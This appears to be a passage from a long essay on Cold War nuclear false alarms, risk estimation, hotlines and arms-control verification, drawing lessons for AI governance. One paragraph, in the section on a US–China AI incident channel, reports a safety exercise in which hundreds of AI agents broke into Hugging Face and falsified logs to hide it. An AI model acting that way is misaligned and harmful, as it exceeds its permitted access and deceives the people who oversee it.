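NORAD replaced the line check with an ordinary test message and added a screen that showed what NORAD was sending. Strategic Air Command had ordered its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but now usually required the officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. Investigators blamed the chip, though Podvig notes that stray twos do not explain why one screen showed six missiles on 6 June, or why another briefly showed 9,000 on 28 May.

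The best-known story from these years is hard to date. Robert Gates, a former member of the White House security staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 in 2012, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm came in the middle of the night in Washington and Odom listened in on the conference. If so, Brzezinski may have still believed in the attack after the officers at the command posts had stopped.

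Official assessments of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data at every step. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are more convincing about the risk of war, since a bomber crew with its engines running would still need many more orders before dropping a bomb. But they also worried that confusion over false data might delay the response to a real attack, and fear of delay gives a military a reason to check warnings less.

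Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little. The officers had sensor displays that showed no attack, yet they kept following their checklists. He imagines the same night with an AI system's assessment on the screen instead of a row of numbers. In that case, calling NORAD might not settle anything if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

### Petrov's night shift

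Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow. A satellite had reported a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes it reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had probably caused the warning. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected towards it. But near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors, producing reflections bright enough to look like rocket motors.

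Petrov reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been only 50/50 about whether it was one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He had learned to expect a massive American attack, so five missiles made no sense to him as the start of a war. Soviet radars had also detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because they could detect missiles only well after launch. His experience as an engineer on the warning system's software probably helped too. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) recounts that the system had entered service before it was fully ready.

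Petrov, popularly credited with saving the world, could not launch anything, and the satellite alarm went automatically to the General Staff whatever he decided. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, says the leadership would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack before retaliating. If he is right, the error Petrov stopped would have faced several more checks. Outsiders know too little about Soviet plans to be sure. Soviet officials had long seen launch on warning as impractical, but their warning systems were improving, and Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy.

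The Soviet Union rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. The next year it apparently began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic, which could watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. Investigators reprimanded Petrov for not writing up his log during the alarm. He thought rewarding him would have meant punishing the system's designers.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues from the episode that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have called for retaliation. That is possible, but Petrov's best reason for doubt also came from doctrine. He had been taught that a real attack would be large, and a programmer could have given a computer the same rule. His suspicion of the system itself, which came from knowing how it worked, would be harder to automate.

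### The dispute over Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. East-West relations were unusually bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and American missiles that could reach the Soviet Union within minutes were about to arrive in Europe. Many historians have written that Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

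The strongest support for this comes from a secret review that the president's intelligence advisers finished in 1990. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published it in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a twelve-year effort to get it released. The advisers drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. They reported that the Soviet Union and its allies had flown more than 36 intelligence missions, grounded most other military flights for a week and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them. They concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

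The advisers also credited Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe who saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to raise his own side's readiness. They called his decision lucky but ill-informed, because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might really be afraid.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses archives in the former Soviet bloc to reject the story. Earlier accounts had emphasised RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project meant to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Miles shows that in 1983 it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence said that the fundamental decisions about it had not yet been made, and the list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986. Soviet-bloc officers had watched similar exercises for years and understood what they were. Miles finds no sign that any leader considered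 a pre-emptive strike.

The American advisers knew what Soviet forces did, while Miles knows more about what Soviet bloc officials said to each other. Both could be largely right, because a nervous army may prepare its weapons without its leaders planning to use them. Miles has the better case that Soviet leaders were not planning a first strike, but he does less to rule out the danger Perroots may have avoided, in which each side answers the other's precautions with more of its own.

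### Explaining eighty years without nuclear use

Deterrence is the most common explanation for why no one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. It explains well why the superpowers avoided deliberately attacking each other. It even helped Petrov judge the warning false, because he assumed that no sane American would provoke Soviet retaliation by firing only five missiles. But deterrence can't stop a leader who believes the other side has already fired, and the wish to guarantee retaliation led to launch on warning.

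Deterrence also has trouble explaining why nuclear weapons were not used in wars against countries that could not retaliate with them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders held back in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War partly because they had come to see nuclear use as morally unacceptable. Fear of a wider war or a shortage of suitable targets may also have restrained them. Surveys suggest that the public would not enforce the taboo. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) that most Americans surveyed would approve of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city if it saved enough American soldiers. A taboo against using the weapons first also offers little protection in a false alarm, because the leader thinks someone else has already broken it.

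Procedures seem to explain why the false alarms did not end in disaster. In June 1980, for example, the second display worked as intended. But the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that people in charge of nuclear weapons sometimes avoided disaster despite failures of control, or for reasons unrelated to control. He calls this luck. Crediting it to good management makes people too confident about the next crisis.

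These explanations can all be true of the same event. The Soviet Union had a procedure for checking satellite warnings, and it was partly luck that the person carrying it out that night understood the software.

### How near the near misses were

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais thinks writers on close calls exaggerate. In *"On the Brink" – Really?* (2017), he argues that careful leaders and effective controls explain the absence of nuclear war better than luck does. Accounts of this period give him some support. Retellings have wrongly given Petrov, whose job was to check warnings, the power to order retaliation, and Arkhipov a veto on the submarine B-59. A short article for CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, wrongly describes Able Archer as a live-fire exercise.

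Sagan replies, in the National Security Archive's summary, that the same faults could have done more harm in worse circumstances. If the chip had failed during a political crisis or a real Soviet missile test, officers might have launched the bombers. Simon Beard, writing for CRASSH, adds that so many near misses look more like a regular product of the system than freak accidents. Governments also kept Petrov's alarm and Perroots's decision secret for years, so there may be other cases that the public has not heard of.

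Each near miss is evidence that something went wrong and that something else caught it. The yearly risk of war by false alarm is the number of alarms per year multiplied by the chance that an alarm gets through every later check. Tertrais looks mostly at the checks, while Sagan looks mostly at the alarms.

The American figures can't easily settle what near misses prove, because they provide good evidence only about the early checks. In eighteen months, duty officers sorted through thousands of signals and sent four to a threat assessment conference. None of those alarms reached a missile attack conference, which is to the officers' credit. But the most important check is the president's decision, and there is no data on how often a president with six minutes to decide would launch on a false warning.

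### What eighty years can tell us

Another approach is to ignore the individual alarms and calculate how likely the whole record of years without nuclear war would be at different levels of risk. If the chance of nuclear war is the same each year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)^80, where *p* is the yearly risk. Suppose someone initially considers yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 3% equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, their updated probability for each risk is proportional to the chance of getting through those 80 years at that risk.

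| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 63% |
| 1% | 45% | 33% | 31% |
| 3% | 9% | 33% | 6% |

Eighty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 3%. But they barely help distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, because the record is only about twice as likely under the lower figure. Yet over the next century, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about a 10% chance of nuclear war, and one of 1% to about 63%.

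Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event next year by adding one to the number of times it has happened and dividing by the number of years observed plus two. With no nuclear wars in 80 years, the estimate is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

The rule's weakness is its starting assumption that, before any evidence, every yearly risk from 0% to 100% was equally likely. This implies a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year. Jeffreys' prior, another common starting assumption, gives a yearly risk of 0.6% from the same 80 years, half the rule's 1.2%. The rule also uses no information about nuclear weapons beyond the number of years without nuclear war. It would give 1.2% for any event, however absurd, that had not happened in 80 years, and it treats 1962 and 1995 as equally dangerous.

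### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Another worry is that people can only study a history in which humanity survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave this effect its name and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have wiped them out.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening on each of 100 planets, and leaves no survivors in nine cases out of ten. On average, 50 planets will escape it, and five will suffer it but still have people afterwards. Historians on those 55 inhabited planets would find that the catastrophe had happened on only 9% of them, although the true chance was 50%.

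In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that people could never discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this biases their estimates. To see why, we can add 100 safer planets to the example, each with only a 1% chance of catastrophe. About 99 of them will have people with a clean record, compared with 50 of the dangerous ones. Someone who is alive and finds a clean record should therefore think it about twice as likely that their planet is one of the safe ones. Their estimate is biased only if they treat their own existence as guaranteed and so ignore the evidence that they survived.

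Thomas's side seems stronger, since people know they are alive, and their being alive is more likely if the risk was low. The dispute matters less for nuclear war, because even in the university modellers' worst estimate, more than 5 billion deaths, many people would probably survive, and they would certainly know there had been a war. The main problem with the 80-year record is that it is short.

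### A model with a very wide answer

Researchers can improve on counting years by breaking the path to war into steps and estimating each one. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler did this for wars in which one country launches because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. The inputs to their model include how often false alarms occur, how likely officers are to recognise them in time, and how likely leaders are to launch if the officers do not.

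Their estimates of the yearly risk run from 0.001% to 7%, a 7,000-fold range, according to CRASSH. At 7% a year, the chance of 80 peaceful years would be only 0.3%, so the highest figures are hard to believe, at least as an average over the whole period, but the lowest remain possible. The range is so wide because nobody has measured how leaders behave at the last step.

Beard compares this model with three other estimates and concludes, with some confidence, that the yearly chance of a nuclear war starting is around 0.1% and could be considerably higher. That confidence seems misplaced, because the four estimates cover different events. One covers only crises like the Cuban missile crisis, Barrett and his colleagues cover only mistaken launches between two countries, and another covers only wars that could cause human extinction. Estimates for separate routes to war should be added together,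 which would give a total higher than any one of them.

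## The hotline, the test ban and the missile treaties

Before 1963, American and Soviet leaders had no quick way to ask each other what was happening. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy. Over the next three decades the two governments set up ways to talk in a crisis and agreed to limit some of their weapons, although neither trusted the other's promises.

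### A line to Moscow

In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline was a set of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to get the words right.

An essay on AI diplomacy in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, reports that the United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that aircraft from American carriers were on their way to help the ship. Soviet forces might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. In October 2016, President Obama used the line to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

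A hotline works best for explaining something the other side can already see. It helps less in a false alarm, because a rival would deny launching missiles whether or not it had launched them.

The two navies made a more detailed arrangement in 1972, the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It banned ships from aiming their guns at each other in mock attacks or shining searchlights at each other's bridges, and banned aircraft from staging mock attacks on ships. Ten years earlier, an American aircraft had blinded the men on the bridge of the submarine B-59 in a similar way. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints, which kept most incidents away from politicians. The agreement did not prevent all collisions. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, where the countries disagreed about the right of passage.

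In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. These offices handle routine notices, such as announcements of upcoming missile tests. Notices only help if they reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after telling Russia about it, but nobody passed the notice on to the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

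Hotlines and notices like these are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms. They are easy to agree to and to drop. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this kind. The War on the Rocks essay points out, however, that a state also warns its neighbours when it abandons an agreed practice.

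### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China are trying to set up something similar for AI. During Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

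Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in the same article, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

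Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The Cold War hotline had no such problem, because Johnson's own navy could tell him where its aircraft were going. With AI, a company may know about an accident before its government does, and even the company may not know everything that happened. VOA mentions a safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If a similar incident happened on a Chinese network, an honest American official could pass on a false account.

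A government might also hesitate to report an incident that reveals how capable its best models are. Triolo thought that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should also cover ways to test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Published accounts of the summit do not describe anyone using the channel, so there is no record yet to judge it by.

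### Three inspections or seven

Limiting weapons requires more trust than exchanging messages, because a government that keeps its promise may fall behind one that cheats. The superpowers first faced this problem in talks about a ban on nuclear tests. They could detect tests in the atmosphere from a distance, partly by the radioactive debris. But an underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and scientists could not always distinguish the two with the seismometers of the time. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

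By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven, down from about 20 a few years before. An essay on AI verification in War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year could guarantee catching a secret test, and if three were useless, it is hard to see how seven could have been enough. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and a government planning a secret test might fear even a small chance of exposure.

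Domestic politics made it hard to compromise on the last four inspections. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and his generals were sceptical. Khrushchev believed that American negotiators had told him three inspections would be enough. He later complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and then looked foolish when Washington asked for more.

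In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, the only ones that seemed to require inspectors. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers carried out most of their tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground.

Better instruments have not removed the political obstacle. A worldwide network of sensors now monitors for nuclear tests, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which covers underground tests, has still not entered into force. This fits the view in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical.

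### Counting what satellites can see

In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* summarises the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's view that Khrushchev might have kept seeking better relations if President Eisenhower had not flaunted American spying. By 1972, the two governments were relying on spying to check compliance with their first missile agreements.

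The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines). The United States kept 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, but could not show how many warheads were inside a missile.

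This left an obvious way around the limit. The United States was replacing older missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that could hit separate targets. A force of 550 used 550 launchers but could deliver 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union followed with multiple warheads, and both arsenals grew during the 1970s without breaking the freeze.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, restricted missile defences. Each country could protect two areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles per area, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The idea was that if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. In a crisis, a country with good defences might also be tempted to strike first and rely on its interceptors to stop whatever missiles the enemy had left.

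Soviet leaders did not accept this reasoning at first. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up missile defences. Kosygin angrily replied that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral".

The ABM Treaty also restricted large radars, which a nationwide defence would need. These radars took years to build and were hard to hide, so the other side could spot a banned one early. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. There they could detect an incoming attack but were badly placed to guide interceptors across the interior.

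Both agreements relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites and sensors, which need no access to the other side's territory. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. A joint commission met in private to discuss anything that looked like a violation.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said the radar would track objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed, and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

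The satellites had found the radar but could not prove what it was for. In 1987 the Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the unfinished site. Two years later it agreed to tear the radar down, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

The Soviet warning system had a gap in the north-east, and filling it legally would have meant building in the far north at much greater cost. If that was the motive, as seems likely, the United States was right about the violation but wrong to see it as preparation for a nationwide defence.

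The case is fairly encouraging as a test of verification. The United States found the radar before it could operate, and the treaty gave it a clear rule to cite. But the dispute lasted six years and ended only after Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations, had come to power.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

By the late 1980s, inspectors were doing work that satellites could not. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

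A complete ban is easier to check than a numerical limit, because a single banned missile proves a violation. But the Soviet Union was still allowed to make the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for years and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in a similar way.

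Scientists dealt with the old problem of underground tests in a similar way. A 1974 treaty had limited them to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it, partly because American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Many seismologists attributed this suspicion to a calibration error. The hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula fitted to American tests would overestimate the size of Soviet ones.

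In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other bring instruments to one of its tests. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans favoured a cable buried near the bomb, which the shock wave crushed as it spread, and the Soviets preferred seismometers. The experiment let them compare both methods on the same explosion. Two years later the governments agreed on detailed rules for checking yields, and the 1974 treaty finally entered into force. The experiment gave both sides shared data and some practice in working together, though two explosions could not remove every uncertainty.

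The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, cut long-range forces, and New START replaced it in 2011.

| Treaty | In force | Main limit for each side | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Up to 185 at short notice by each side over 13 years, plus a permanent watch at one factory |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads by formula | More than 600 by the United States and more than 400 by Russia |
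| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | Up to 18 a year by each side, 328 in all |

START I credited each type of missile with a set number of warheads. New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles, which required closer inspection. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors received a list of the warheads on each missile at a base, then chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. But New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because the weapons were normally in storage and an inspector would have found none on the bomber.

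Each side could check up to ten missiles a year in this way. If 10% of the missiles carried extra warheads and the inspectors chose ten at random, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^10). If only 1% did, the chance would fall to about 10%. The real odds were somewhat lower, because some visits were to bomber bases. The inspections were therefore better at catching widespread cheating, which could change the military balance, than at catching a few extra warheads.

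Between visits, the two countries sent each other notices. Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, so that satellites could follow it. Each side had to report when one of its heavy bombers left the country for more than 24 hours, according to Kimball. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 19,852 notices, which the two countries had exchanged through the centres they agreed to open in 1987.

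### Why rivals rarely agree to limits

Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive for both sides and often leave neither ahead. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why. A state will limit its weapons only if it can check that its rival is doing the same, but the access it needs may also show it where the rival's weapons are, how they work and how to destroy them. No agreement is possible if enough access to prevent cheating would expose too much.

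Missile silos were easy to cover in a treaty because satellites had already found them, so counting them revealed little more. Mobile missiles were harder because a constant record of their locations would help an attacker. Under New START, covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without learning their design.

American behaviour in 1987 supports the argument. The United States had asked for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites anywhere in the Soviet Union. When Soviet negotiators showed that they might agree, the American military, intelligence agencies and companies realised that Soviet inspectors could demand the same access to their own facilities. The United States dropped the proposal and settled for inspections at listed sites.

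The argument explains less about the test-ban talks. Fear of spying gave the Soviet Union good reason to resist inspections in general, but seven visits a year would probably not have revealed much more than three. The risk of exposure also depends on how likely a government thinks an attack is. Gorbachev accepted far more access than his predecessors had, although the Soviet Union still had many secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman identify a real obstacle, but its size depends partly on the politics that Panda emphasises.

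Their trade-off also matters for proposals to limit AI training, because an inspector who checks a data centre might learn the company's methods.

### What the treaties changed

Sceptics argue that the treaties mostly recorded what both sides already wanted. The United States had stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967, five years before SALT I froze them. When the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, neither had a missile defence that could stop a large attack. ChinaTalk's account of the period, drawing on the historian Hal Brands, suggests that serious talks began only when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. The rivalry then shifted from numbers to quality, and the United States invested in stealth aircraft and more accurate weapons.

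New START offers some of the best evidence for this view. When the treaty took effect in 2011, Russia had 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. Russia was already below limits that it had seven years to meet. The United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, so it had to make cuts, but not very deep ones.

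Some of the largest reductions also happened without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no agreed inspections. By then the Cold War was ending, and Bush worried about who would control the Soviet weapons.

The INF Treaty is harder to explain this way. Both countries destroyed expensive missiles, some of which had been in service for only a few years. Gorbachev's change of policy made that possible, but the treaty committed both countries to it and let each check that the other complied.

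Even a limit that matches existing plans can be useful, because governments often plan for the worst when they do not know what a rival is doing. A ceiling and regular inspections give them a reason to build less. The benefit is hard to measure because nobody knows what each country would have built otherwise. SALT I did not stop the growth in warheads, which continued worldwide until 1986. The later treaties seem to have made cuts more orderly and harder to reverse secretly, but the end of the Cold War probably explains most of the fall in warheads.

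The treaties did not survive when one side no longer wanted them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. The Soviet Union had said this would be grounds for leaving START I, but Russia stayed in. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspectors had the right to look for the missile.

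### The end of New START

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023 the United States for the first time accused Russia of violating the treaty, citing its refusal to allow inspections, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). The next month Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, though it would keep to the main limits. Russia stopped sending data and notices, and the United States stopped sending its own in response.

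Russia's suspension of New START showed how much satellites could do by themselves. The U.S. State Department concluded with high confidence in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) that Russia had made no large-scale move above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. It could not tell from satellites alone, which was the same problem that had led negotiators to count launchers in 1972.

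New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a better one (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires*, 2026). His officials objected that New START did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal.

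Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In August, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said there was no information that the United States had exceeded them, although it was preparing for a possible expansion of its arsenal, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*. Half a year is too short to show that the treaty had not been holding anyone back, as sceptics could argue, and neither side can now inspect the other's missiles to confirm that it is keeping to the limits.

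Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. As of December, no two of the three were negotiating limits.

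The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, while China has about 600. China has usually said that the other two must make deep cuts before it will discuss limits on its own arsenal. Xi did not repeat this condition in his published statement before the meeting, but that is weak evidence that China's position has changed. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi did propose regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis.

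## Inspecting nuclear material: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

The missile treaties let two rivals check weapons that both already had. Keeping other countries from building nuclear weapons is a separate job, and much of it falls to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957. Its inspectors visit reactors and fuel plants to check that civilian nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons. Panda notes that people who want to apply nuclear lessons to AI, for instance through an "IAEA for AI", often confuse the two jobs.

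### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It sets separate rules for the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

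Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea is the only member to have announced that it was leaving. The treaty's promise to disarm has no deadline, and members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades about how little the five recognised nuclear powers have done to keep it.

The treaty leaves enrichment and reprocessing plants under national control, subject to inspection. The planners of 1946 had rejected this arrangement.

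### What the inspectors check

A government first declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Each plant then keeps accounts in which the opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal the closing stock. IAEA inspectors compare these accounts with their own counts, weights and laboratory samples. They also seal containers so that nobody can open them unnoticed, and install cameras where material might leave. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field and covered over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

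These checks are called safeguards. Their formal aim is to detect in time if a country diverts a significant quantity of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The IAEA Bulletin explained that the last phrase means the agency does not have to find out what the missing material is for. Inspectors therefore have to do less of the guessing about intentions that had worried the planners of 1946.

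A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's safeguards glossary also gives estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The agency uses these estimates to decide how soon it should be able to detect a loss.

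| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in fresh fuel or other compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

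In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) argues that a month is too long because a country that diverted metal could finish the bomb parts before inspectors noticed, and too short for governments to apply diplomatic pressure even if inspectors noticed at once. Cochran also thinks the significant quantities should be about eight times smaller, because a skilled designer could get a Hiroshima-sized explosion from about 3 kg of plutonium. However, the agency's times already assume the worst case, in which a country has built and tested everything except the nuclear parts, and most countries would need much longer.

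If inspectors find something they cannot explain, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 countries. The board can declare that a country is not complying and refer it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But any one of five countries can veto sanctions, and these are the same five that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

### How much plutonium could go missing

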